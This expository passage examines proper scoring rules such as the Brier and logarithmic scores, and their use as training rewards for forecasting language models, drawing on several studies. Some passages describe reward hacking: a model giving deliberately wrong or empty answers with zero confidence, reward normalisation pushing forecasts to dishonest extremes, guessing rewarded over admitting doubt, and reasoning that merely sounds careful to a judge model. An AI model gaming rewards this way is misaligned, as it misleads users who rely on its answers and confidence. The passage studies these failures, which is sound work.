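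Some writers think one rule is best for every purpose. Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, derived the Brier score from four axioms. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* accepts three of them and rejects the fourth, *neutrality*. Neutrality requires the expected loss from reporting one probability when another is correct to stay the same if we swap the two. Selten argued that this is fair because, when one of two theories is right and we don't know which, we should treat an error the same way in both directions. The Brier score meets this condition, but the logarithmic score doesn't, as the earlier comparison of 70% and 90% showed.

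Selten also thought the logarithmic score too sensitive to tiny probabilities. There is usually no good reason to give an event a one-in-100,000 chance rather than a one-in-10-billion chance, but if it happens, the penalty is 11.5 for the first forecast and 23.0 for the second. A forecaster who said zero would receive an infinite penalty, which Selten compared to an "unforgivable sin".

McCutcheon replies that anyone who really gives an event zero probability would accept unlimited bets against it, so the infinite penalty is fair. Errors in tiny probabilities also matter little on average. If the correct probability is one in 100,000, saying one in 10 billion adds only about 0.0001 to the expected penalty. That average holds in the long run, but a tournament may have only a hundred questions. If one such event happens, it raises the average penalty of a forecaster who said one in 10 billion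 by 0.115 more than that of one who said one in 100,000. This difference is larger than the expected penalty added by saying 50% on every question when 70% is correct.

McCutcheon's own case for the logarithmic score is strongest when there are more than two possible outcomes. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and, if it lands tails, rolls a possibly biased die. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a 70% chance. Amy thinks the die would land on six a third of the time, and Beatrice thinks half the time. The coin lands heads, so the die isn't rolled. Brier's original formula, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast and result for all three outcomes, gives Amy 0.140 and Beatrice 0.135. Amy's score is worse because of her opinion about the die.

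The logarithmic score gives them equal scores because it depends only on the probability given to what happened. Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill proved in 1966 that, with three or more outcomes, the only smooth proper rules with this property are the logarithmic score and its multiples. McCutcheon shows that the result holds without assuming smoothness.

Combining questions can change a Brier ranking too. In McCutcheon's example, one forecaster gives rain a 50% chance in both New York and Tokyo, and another gives it 33⅓% in New York and 80% in Tokyo. Both forecasters treat the two cities' weather as independent, and it rains in both cities.

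| How we score them | 50% and 50% | 33⅓% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, city by city | 0.500 | 0.484 |
| Brier, four joint outcomes | 0.750 | 0.844 |
| Logarithmic, either way | 1.386 | 1.322 |

The second forecaster wins if we score each city separately but loses under the Brier score if we treat the weather in both cities as a single question with four possible answers. An organizer who uses the Brier score therefore also has to decide how to divide the questions.

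Bickel points out that students may find a rule unfair if it can give a better score to someone who was less confident in the right answer. Suppose one student assigns 50% to the right answer and 50% to one wrong answer. Another assigns 45% to the right answer and splits the rest equally between two wrong answers. Brier's original formula, in which lower scores are better, gives the first student 0.50 and the second 0.45.

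These differences often have little effect on a final ranking. Bickel compared the rules on exams that 1,030 Stanford students took over five years, with 15 questions and four possible answers to each. The rank correlation between total Brier and logarithmic scores was 0.991, where 1 would mean an identical order. In an older experiment, 72 people forecast share prices, and the correlation between their average scores was only 0.864. The choice of rule is more likely to matter when forecasters are nearly equal or when some make very confident mistakes.

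Bickel also found that the logarithmic score was often the least distorted by risk aversion, at least under one standard model of it. The distortions were usually small under all three rules.

### Serving every user at once

A weather service can't fit its scoring rule to its users' decisions because it doesn't know what most of those decisions are. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) looked for forecasts that would be good enough for every user. They measure a user's *regret*, how much worse the user does by trusting the forecasts than by acting on the event's overall frequency every time. They show that optimizing forecasts for one rule, such as the Brier score, cannot guarantee low regret for every user.

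Forecaster C from the earlier calibration example shows how this happens. C said 60% for 20 days, of which 18 were wet, and 40% for the other 80, of which 12 were wet. C's Brier score of 0.188 is better than the 0.21 from forecasting 30% every day. But someone who follows C's forecasts and takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 35% would carry it every day. On the scale above, this person loses 0.35 on each of the 70 dry days, for a total of 24.5. With a constant forecast of 30%, the same person would leave the umbrella at home and lose 0.65 on each of the 30 wet days, for a total of 19.5.

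Calibrated forecasts prevent this, but Kleinberg and colleagues show that calibration is more than users need. Suppose a forecaster sorted the days as C did but said 80% and 20%. These forecasts are miscalibrated, because the true frequencies are 90% and 15%, but no user would do worse with them than with a constant 30%, whatever their threshold.

Kleinberg and colleagues define the *U-calibration error* as the largest regret under any proper rule whose scores stay between −1 and 1. Every user's average regret shrinks towards zero if and only if this error grows more slowly than the number of forecasts. They give a randomized procedure that keeps the expected error to roughly the square root of the number of forecasts, even when an adversary chooses the outcomes. No procedure can guarantee a bound this low for ordinary calibration error.

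The definition excludes the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit. The guarantee is also modest, since it compares the forecasts only with the overall frequency. If one forecaster does at least as well as another at every threshold, every proper rule will score that forecaster at least as well. Ada and Bruno each do better at some thresholds, so ranking them still requires weighting the thresholds.

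### One model trained under five rules

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of scoring rule matters when the rule is used as a training reward. They started five training runs from the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and changed only the rule.

The questions came from news events between July 2024 and January 2026. One was whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff in February 2026. Turtel and colleagues used 7,076 questions for training and kept 965 for testing. For each question, they gave the model summaries of news from before a cutoff date and took the outcome from later news. About 28% of the events happened.

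During training, the model gave eight answers to each question. The program scored each answer, subtracted the group's average reward, and made the better answers more likely. Two rules that give their best expected score to the same forecast can therefore correct errors at different rates, depending on the forecast. Suppose the model gives an event a 1% chance in one answer and 10% in another, and the event happens. The rewards differ by 0.17 under the Brier score and 2.30 under the logarithmic score. If the answers were 50% and 59%, the rewards would differ by 0.08 and 0.17, respectively. Training with the logarithmic score concentrates much more on correcting very low forecasts than training with the Brier score does.

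The other rules were the spherical score and two that Turtel and colleagues defined directly by their weights on thresholds. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low thresholds, with a peak at 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) puts most of its weight on thresholds around 50%. To keep the penalties finite, the program raised forecasts below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowered those above 99.9% to 99.9%.

The table gives the results on the test questions, with the logarithmic score shown as a penalty. AUC measures discrimination as the chance that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and higher is better.

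| Training reward | Logarithmic score | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 |
| Logarithmic | 0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 |
| Brier | 0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 |
| Spherical | 0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 |

Training under each of the five rules improved the Brier score by 0.013 to 0.021, and all five improvements were statistically significant. The differences between rules were smaller, and the model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score by only 0.0005.

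Turtel and colleagues then used a statistical model to estimate how much of each improvement came from changes in bias, information and noise. *Bias* is a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall. *Information* is how far the forecasts vary with things that help predict the outcome, and *noise* is variation that doesn't help. The figures below are percentages of the original model's Brier score, as estimated with the statistical model. A positive number means training helped.

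| Training reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 |
| Brier | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 |

The logarithmic and Brier rewards each produced an estimated improvement of about 10%, but Brier training added more information, while logarithmic training removed more noise. Turtel and colleagues suggest that low noise matters most to people who act on a single forecast, because averaging several forecasts can remove noise but not bias. They also suggest, but didn't test, combining models trained under different rules, since their errors may partly cancel.

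Most of these results come from one training run per rule, so luck may explain some of the differences. Turtel and colleagues repeated the Brier and logarithmic runs with three random starting points each. This time the models trained on the logarithmic score had a slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662, and AUC was equal. The contrast in information and noise remained, so it is the better-supported finding, though three runs per rule are still few.

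The experiment used one model and one set of questions, and it didn't tune the training settings for each rule. The runs also used unequal computing power, because the version trained with Beta(8,8) wrote about seven times as much text as the one trained with the spherical score. Three of the five authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that trains forecasting models and whose software built the question set. Turtel and colleagues don't conclude that any rule is best in general. The logarithmic score poses a further problem for developers who add it to a separate reward for correct answers, because its penalty has no upper limit.

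### Is accuracy the only epistemic aim?

The scoring argument also assumes that accuracy is what we want from a system's beliefs. Philosophers call the strongest version of this view *veritism*. Meacham explains in *Can All-Accuracy Accounts Justify Evidential Norms?* that veritists treat accuracy as the only thing beliefs should aim at, and accept rules for forming beliefs only if those rules promote accuracy. Pluralists think other things, such as understanding or following the evidence, are also valuable for their own sake.

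Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, argue that valuing accuracy alone doesn't even commit us to using a strictly proper rule. They consider raising the gap between forecast and outcome to the power of 1.5 or 3 instead of squaring it. Both rules give a perfect score to certainty in the truth, and both give better scores as a forecast moves towards the truth. But someone who thinks an event is 70% likely would get the best expected score by reporting about 84% with a power of 1.5, or 60% with a power of 3. They compare this to exams, where teachers who all value correct answers may still choose to encourage or discourage guessing.

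The philosopher James Joyce defends strictly proper rules because he thinks a rational person shouldn't expect another set of probabilities to be more accurate than their own. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard reply that he is valuing coherence or self-trust as well as accuracy. If they are right, that is a problem for veritists, who value only accuracy, but developers have a simpler reason to use strictly proper rules. They want to know the probability a system actually holds. Levinstein gives another reason, which is that someone who will act on a forecast, but doesn't yet know in which decision, will judge it by a strictly proper rule as long as they can't rule out any range of thresholds.

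Levinstein's approach also gives more weight to some subjects than to others. We are much more likely to need to know the chance of rain than the chance that the Sahara contains an odd number of grains of sand. Veritists such as Joyce want a measure of accuracy to ignore what a belief is about. Developers can't really ignore subject matter, because they have to choose which questions to train and test a system on.

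Epistemic aims conflict more clearly in science. In *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, Boge treats truth, knowledge and understanding as things scientists may want for their own sake, and says which comes first depends on the research context. His example is the protein-structure system AlphaFold2. Biologists have three problems to solve: which forces determine a protein's shape, how it folds so quickly, and how to work out the shape from the protein's sequence of amino acids. AlphaFold2 solves only the last of these problems. Its training mostly penalized errors in the predicted positions of atoms and never required a mechanism. Boge quotes researchers who complain that it "has not led us to a deeper mechanistic understanding" of folding.

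Boge doesn't find this case very worrying. The developers knew what they were giving up, and accurate structures are valuable knowledge anyway. There is also some evidence that AlphaFold2 learned something about the energy of different shapes, which might help researchers find the mechanism.

He worries more when scientists don't notice that they are training for the wrong thing. Particle physicists trained neural networks to compress and reconstruct images of known jets, the sprays of particles from a collision. They hoped that a badly reconstructed image would reveal new physics. The early results looked promising, but the unusual jets in those tests happened to be the more complex ones. When a later team swapped the two kinds of jet, the method failed. The networks had minimized the average squared error, mostly by reproducing bright pixels. That error was calculated correctly, but it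 measured how hard an image was to reconstruct, not how new the physics was.

In both cases, it is still clear whether a prediction came true. Researchers can sometimes turn a request for understanding into further forecasts, for example by asking a system how a protein's shape will change if they alter one amino acid. Good answers would be evidence that the system had captured something about the mechanism. But a system might answer every such question correctly without giving people an explanation they can follow, and this would not lower its forecasting score.

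### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Some people think that when evidence is thin, we should hold a range of probabilities, such as 20% to 80%, without favoring any single number in it. Philosophers call such ranges *imprecise probabilities*. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed in 2012 that no scoring rule that returns a single number can be strictly proper for them.

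The Brier score illustrates the difficulty. Suppose we extend it to let a forecaster report "20% to 80%", and we have to choose a penalty for that report. For simplicity, let the penalty be the same whether or not the event happens. A forecast of exactly 50% always gets a penalty of 0.25.

- If the range gets 0.30, nobody should ever report it, because saying 50% gives a better score whatever happens.
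- If it gets 0.20, someone who believes exactly 50% should claim to have the range instead.
- If it gets 0.25, the score gives no reason to report the range rather than 50%.

Making the penalty depend on the outcome doesn't help, because the same three possibilities arise with some other number in place of 50%. Seidenfeld and colleagues found a way to avoid the problem for people who follow certain cautious decision rules, but their score is a list of numbers to compare in order. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard mention that Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler would instead weaken Joyce's requirement to accommodate ranges.

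Training on an ordinary score therefore teaches a system to give one number even when the evidence barely supports any. A government deciding whether to pay for more research may want to know whether a forecast of 50% reflects ignorance or a well-studied coin toss, but the score doesn't reward the system for reporting the difference. Some people accept this because they think a rational forecaster always has a single probability. A single number also suits decisions such as whether to buy insurance, where a person must act as if the chance were above or below some threshold.

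### Agreement on the ideal forecast

A defender of the scoring argument can reply that strictly proper rules differ only in how they rank imperfect forecasts, because whoever reports the correct probabilities has the best expected score under all of them. If Ada and Bruno had both known that 90% was correct and said so, the choice of rule would have made no difference. Better forecasts therefore reduce this kind of disagreement, whereas knowing exactly how many people prefer each of two answers doesn't reduce a disagreement about whose preference should count.

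This reply is convincing about the choice among proper rules, but less so during training, because real systems never reach the ideal. If a model could learn only Ada's forecasts or only Bruno's, it would learn Ada's under Brier training and Bruno's under logarithmic training. The results from Turtel and colleagues suggest that the choice of rule usually has a small effect on overall accuracy compared with the benefit of training at all. Developers can also publish every forecast with its outcome, so a hospital and a concert organizer can each apply the weights that fit their decisions.

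The reply doesn't help with understanding or with ranges, because people disagree there about the ideal itself. A biologist who wants a mechanism would still be dissatisfied with perfect predictions of every protein's shape. Someone who believes in imprecise probabilities would say that no single number is the correct report when there is little evidence.

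## Using a proper score as a training reward

When developers use a proper score as the reward in *reinforcement learning*, the score changes the forecaster as well as grading it. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities it computes, so it writes different attempts when given the same question several times. A program gives each attempt a reward, and training adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The reward usually depends only on how the attempt ends, but the adjustment applies to everything the model wrote, including its reasoning.

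### Why rewarding correct answers teaches guessing

The usual reward for training models to reason about mathematics or facts is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to an exam that gives no marks for a blank. They asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

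If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong answer or "I don't know" gets 0, a random guess at a birthday has an expected reward of about 0.003, because it is right about once in 365 times. Guessing is therefore better than admitting uncertainty, however small the chance of being right, and a confident guess gets the same reward as a hesitant one. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models that are identical except that one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses. The model that always guesses would score higher on most of the tests developers use to compare models.

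Some of these errors start before reinforcement learning, when a model learns to predict a large body of text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong at that stage, even if the text contains no mistakes. Rewards for correctness help explain why later training doesn't remove the errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeated the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*.

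Exams often discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and a blank earns 0, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Training a model with this scoring rewards it for telling whether its chance of being right is above or below 75%, but not for distinguishing 80% from 99%.

### Adding a Brier score to the reward

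Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence with each answer and rewarded it for both. Let $c$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and let $q$ be the stated confidence. The reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

At full confidence, a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −1. At 50% confidence, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25. A wrong answer at zero confidence gets 0.

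That last case looks like a loophole, because a model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting no confidence in it. Damani and colleagues prove that this never pays. Their theorem has two parts:

1. Whatever answer the model gives, its expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance that the answer is right.
2. Among answers with honest confidence, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

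The first part holds because the Brier score is proper and the stated confidence doesn't affect whether the answer is correct. For the second part, suppose an answer has a chance $p$ of being right. An honest confidence has an expected Brier penalty of $p(1-p)$, so the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2,$$

which rises with $p$. An answer with a 50% chance of being right expects 0.25, so it beats a deliberately wrong answer.

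The logarithmic score doesn't have this property. An honest answer then expects

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward with Brier score | Expected reward with logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic score, a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence gets a higher expected reward than any honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Both rules are strictly proper, so both reward honest confidence in whatever answer the model gives, but they differ in which answer they encourage.

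More generally, let $S(p,1)$ and $S(p,0)$ be the penalties for a confidence of $p$ in a right and a wrong answer. The second part of the theorem holds if the reward for a correct answer is at least $S(p,1)-S(p,0)$ for every $p$. With the Brier score, this difference is $1-2p$, which is never more than 1. With the logarithmic score, it grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so no finite reward is large enough. A developer who doesn't allow confidences below 0.1% could make the second part hold again by setting the reward for a correct answer to about 7 points.

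The Brier version also depends on the size of the reward for correctness. If a correct answer earned half a point instead of one, an answer with a 40% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.04, and the deliberately wrong answer would again score higher. When Damani and colleagues removed the reward for correctness altogether, the model soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which earned a perfect Brier score with zero accuracy.

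They also tested the logarithmic version on a small artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw, but it could instead give an invalid answer with zero confidence. After training with the logarithmic score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time. After training with the Brier score, it made real predictions and got 34.4% of them right.

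On a realistic set of questions, however, the logarithmic version did not collapse. Its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. Damani and colleagues suspect the result depends on the data and model size. Even a model that would earn more reward by giving up may not try it often enough in training to learn to do so.

### What the combined reward achieved

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions so that the model would often have good reason to doubt its answer. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other datasets covering mathematics, science, common sense and general knowledge.

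| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA Brier score | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

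The combined reward gave about the same accuracy as rewarding correctness alone, but it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.03 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.21 on the other datasets. The model trained only for correctness gave nearly every answer a confidence of 90% to 100%. Its AUC was 0.50, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The combined reward raised the AUC to 0.69.

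That comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers didn't ask the correctness-only model for a confidence until after training. The third row of the table is a harder test, in which a second model learned to predict whether the first model's answers were right. This approach came close to matching the combined reward on HotpotQA, but the combined reward did better on the other datasets and needs only one model.

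Most of the improvement in Brier score on HotpotQA, from 0.37 to 0.21, came from removing excess confidence. Reporting the model's average accuracy, 62%, as the confidence in every answer would be enough to lower the score to 0.236. The smaller drop from 0.236 to 0.21 came from telling right answers from wrong ones.

The averages on the other sets also hide large differences. On a set of obscure factual questions, the model with the combined reward was right 12% of the time and still had an ECE of 0.34. On common-sense questions, its ECE was 0.30, while the correctness-only model's was 0.09. The correctness-only model was usually almost certain of its answers, and it happened to be right on 91% of these questions, so its confidence was almost justified.

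Damani and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. The ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, only slightly better than with a reward for correctness alone. Like the exam with deducted marks, this reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%.

### How a training algorithm can undo a proper score

The model learns from the reward after the training algorithm has transformed it, and the transformed reward may not be proper even if the original was. A popular algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) takes a group of attempts at the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Subtracting the average is harmless, but dividing by the standard deviation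 can make a dishonest forecast the best one.

To see why, suppose an event has a true chance $p$ and the model makes many attempts at forecasting it. All of them face the same outcome. Let $R(r,1)$ and $R(r,0)$ be the rewards for reporting $r$ if the event happens and if it doesn't. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the group's average rewards in those two cases, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ the standard deviations. With subtraction alone, the average push that training gives to a report of $r$ is

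$$p\,\bigl(R(r,1)-\mu_1\bigr) + (1-p)\,\bigl(R(r,0)-\mu_0\bigr).$$

The averages don't depend on $r$, so this is largest at $r=p$ if the reward is strictly proper. After the division, the push is approximately

$$\frac{p}{\sigma_1}\bigl(R(r,1)-\mu_1\bigr) + \frac{1-p}{\sigma_0}\bigl(R(r,0)-\mu_0\bigr).$$

This has the same form, but with $p/\sigma_1$ and $(1-p)/\sigma_0$ as the weights on the two outcomes. Training therefore favors the report that would be honest for someone whose belief had those proportions:

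$$r = \frac{p/\sigma_1}{p/\sigma_1 + (1-p)/\sigma_0}.$$

Suppose the true chance is 70%, and the standard deviation is 0.1 when the event happens and 0.3 when it doesn't. The weights are $0.7/0.1 = 7$ and $0.3/0.3 = 1$, so training pushes the model towards $7/8$, or 87.5%.

Unequal spreads like these are normal. If the attempts cluster closely around a report $r$, the rewards vary more when the less expected outcome occurs. Under any smooth strictly proper rule, the ratio of $\sigma_0$ to $\sigma_1$ is then about $r/(1-r)$. For attempts around 75%, the ratio is 3 to 1, as in the example.

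The distortion also compounds. If a model's attempts start around the correct 70%, the division moves the target to about 84%. As the attempts approach 84%, the spreads change and the target moves to about 93%, then 97%, and so on towards certainty. For an event with a true chance of 30%, the target moves towards 0% instead.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this pattern in two experiments that used the logarithmic score as the reward. The first used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability, and a minimal model that could report any whole percentage from 1% to 99%. With the division, the model learned to report 1% for every category below 50% and 99% for every category above it. Its ECE was 0.239 with the division and 0.002 without it.

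In the second experiment, the language model Qwen3-4B predicted whether disrupting a gene in a real experiment would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.292 with division by the spread and 0.036 without it. Two other common algorithms, which don't divide by the spread, also produced well-calibrated predictions.

The share of forecasts on the right side of 50% hardly changed in either experiment. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem, because moving a forecast from 70% to 99% leaves it on the same side.

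Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the formula to any number of options. It divides each option's true probability by that option's standard deviation, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. With more than two options, the distortion can also make forecasts too cautious or move probability between options. Suppose three options have true chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and standard deviations of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. Training then pushes the model towards about 29%, 53% and 18%, which wrongly ranks the second option as the most likely.

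Their system, AlphaBet, trains a language model to search old news articles and forecast events from the prediction market Polymarket. On 230 later events, training lowered the model's multi-option Brier score, which runs from 0 (best) to 2, from 0.731 to 0.626. Dividing the probability equally among the options would have scored 0.771. AlphaBet still did worse than the market, on average assigning the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability implied by the market price.

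The fall to 0.626 reflects the whole system, so Ye and colleagues isolated the effect of the division by running matched training with and without it. When the reward was the Brier score, the model trained with the division had a Brier score of 0.763, and the model trained without it had 0.673. About half of this gap comes from unusable answers, which received the worst possible score. The model trained with the division gave 121 of them in 3,188 forecasts, and the other gave 3. When the reward was the logarithmic score, hardly any answers were unusable, but the Brier scores were still 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The division therefore made the probabilities themselves worse, and in these runs it made them too extreme.

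Leaving out the division fixes this. Damani and colleagues had already done so, following earlier forecasting work. Another option is to avoid reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes small models that answer questions such as which unit of a public legal office should handle a court letter. These models compute their probabilities directly instead of writing them as text, so ordinary training can improve the proper score without sampling attempts. Antunes and colleagues note that this reaches the same optimum with less noise. However, the method doesn't suit a model that must first write out its reasoning or search for evidence.

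Even a small safeguard can break propriety. To avoid infinite penalties, Ye and colleagues treated any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when they used the logarithmic score. They show that someone who believes an event is 99.95% likely then gets the best expected score by reporting 100%, because the penalty if the event doesn't happen is the same either way. The false report improves the expected score by only about 0.0005, but it removes all warning of a rare disaster.

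### Prizes for the best forecaster

A prize for the best score can reward exaggeration, as in the earlier contest between two forecasters over a single day's rain. The same problem arises in larger contests.

Suppose 20 people enter a contest to forecast ten independent events, and everyone knows that each event has a 70% chance of happening. If they all report 70% every time, they tie, and each has a 5% chance of winning a random draw. If one of them reports 75% every time instead, that person wins outright whenever at least eight of the events happen, which has a probability of 38%, even though their expected Brier score is worse than the others' by only 0.0025.

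Adding questions helps only slowly. With 100 questions, the person who reports 75% still has about a 30% chance of winning, which happens if at least 73 of the events occur.

The same thing can happen without contestants. A developer might train 20 versions of a model and release the one that comes first on a leaderboard. If the versions are about equally good, the winner will tend to be one whose errors happened to lean toward the outcomes that occurred. An algorithm that rewarded only the best attempt in each group would be worse. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 100% would beat every lower forecast 70% of the time.

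The simplest repair is to make the reward proportional to the score, as the theory of proper scoring rules requires. If there has to be a single prize, the organizer can draw the winner by lottery and give better scores a higher chance. With $n$ contestants, each could win with probability

$$\frac{1 + (\text{average Brier score of the others}) - (\text{own Brier score})}{n}.$$

These probabilities add up to 1, and each contestant's chance is linear in their own score, so honesty is again the best strategy. In the contest above, the person who reports 75% would have a 4.99% chance instead of 5%.

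The lottery is an unreliable way to find the best forecaster, though. Someone who correctly predicted all ten outcomes with certainty would have only about a 6% chance of winning. A contest can also publish everyone's scores, so that people don't decide whom to trust based on a lucky draw.

### Freedom to choose the questions

A forecaster who can choose which questions to answer can improve their average score without forecasting any better. An honest forecaster who answers only questions with a 99% chance of "yes" expects a Brier score of about 0.01, while an equally honest one who answers questions with a 70% chance expects 0.21.

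The deliberately wrong answers in the experiments by Damani and colleagues show the same problem. The model's confidence is a forecast of the event "my answer is correct", and the model chooses the answer. If only the quality of that forecast is rewarded, the model can score well by giving a predictably wrong answer with low confidence. The added reward for correct answers favors answers that are more useful.

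In other settings, the developer can fix the list of questions in advance and score every one. If a forecaster skips a question, the program can score it as a forecast of 50%. This makes skipping unattractive whenever the forecaster's belief $p$ differs from 50%, because reporting $p$ improves the score by $(p-0.5)^2$ on average.

A better default is a reference forecast $b$, such as a market price from just before the forecast was due. The reward is then the reference's Brier penalty minus the forecaster's, and a skipped question earns 0. For an honest forecaster with a belief of $p$, the expected reward is

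$$(b-p)^2.$$

Subtracting the reference's score keeps the rule proper, unlike dividing by it, and easy questions earn almost nothing if the reference is also near 99%. But the forecaster still has a reason to look for questions on which the reference forecast was made carelessly or is out of date. Beating a stale price earns as much as beating a fresh one, although it is less useful.

### Lucky forecasts and bad reasoning

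Suppose a model makes two forecasts of an event whose correct probability is 70%. In one, it weighs the evidence carefully and reports 70%, and in the other, it misreads a news article and reports 95%. If the event happens, the careless forecast gets the better Brier score, 0.0025 against 0.09, and training makes the misreading more likely.

The careful attempt has the better expected score, 0.21 against 0.27, so over enough questions training should favor it. But the careless one scores better 70% of the time. It would take about 50 independent questions like this one for a typical 95% interval to show which attempt is better.

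Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, argue that forecasting is harder to train than mathematics. A model can earn a high reward for a forecast by reporting 0% or 100% and being lucky, whereas it can hardly solve a difficult mathematics problem without sound reasoning. Comparable events can also be rare. The United States holds a presidential election once every four years, and each has its own circumstances.

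Training on the same questions repeatedly makes the problem worse. A proper score favors the correct probability on average across the possible outcomes, but each training question has only one recorded outcome. On a second or third pass, the model gets the best score by memorizing that outcome and reporting 0% or 100%. Lee and colleagues mention stopping training early as one way to limit this.

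They also suggest using market prices, which are less noisy than a single outcome. They describe an earlier experiment that counted a forecast as correct if it was within 15 points of the market price, on the side of the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% was correct. This rule would be a flawed reward, because a model that repeated the price would always be correct.

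Adding a penalty for departing from the market price is less drastic, but it isn't proper either. Suppose the total penalty is half the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, plus half the squared gap between the forecast and the price. If the price is 60%, a model whose own estimate is 80% minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 70%. This may be worthwhile when there are few similar questions to learn from, though it will be hard for such a model to beat the market. Lee and colleagues also suggest giving the model the price as information, which leaves the reward proper.

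Another of their proposals is to score the model on related questions too. A model forecasting an election might also have to predict whether a candidate will lead the polls in October. A model is less likely to get several questions right by luck than one. This keeps the reward tied to outcomes, provided the questions are not so closely related that the model would get them all right or all wrong together.

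Ye and colleagues instead get more from each event by having the model forecast it on several dates as news arrives. This improved AlphaBet's Brier score to 0.626, from 0.668 with training on one date per event. The gain was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed. But all the forecasts of one event are scored against the same outcome, so an unlikely outcome makes the reward misleading for all of them.

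Finally, Lee and colleagues propose rewarding the reasoning itself. A second language model would judge whether the reasoning was sound, perhaps after learning from experts' comparisons of pairs of answers. This would penalize misreading the article even when the event happened. But the model being trained would again be rewarded for approval, which it could earn by sounding careful to the judge.

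It is also hard to know whether the written reasoning produced the forecast. Xu and colleagues point out that a coherent explanation can be unfaithful, meaning its conclusion doesn't follow from the steps before it. This is particularly hard to detect in forecasting because nobody knows the outcome when the model makes the forecast.

In a related test, Damani and colleagues trained separate models to judge whether an answer was right, either from ordinary reasoning or from text in which the answering model also analyzed its own doubts. The smaller judging models did better with the analysis, so it contained useful information, but the largest did about equally well with both. The test doesn't show that the answering model used its analysis when it stated its confidence.

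### Conduct that the score doesn't measure

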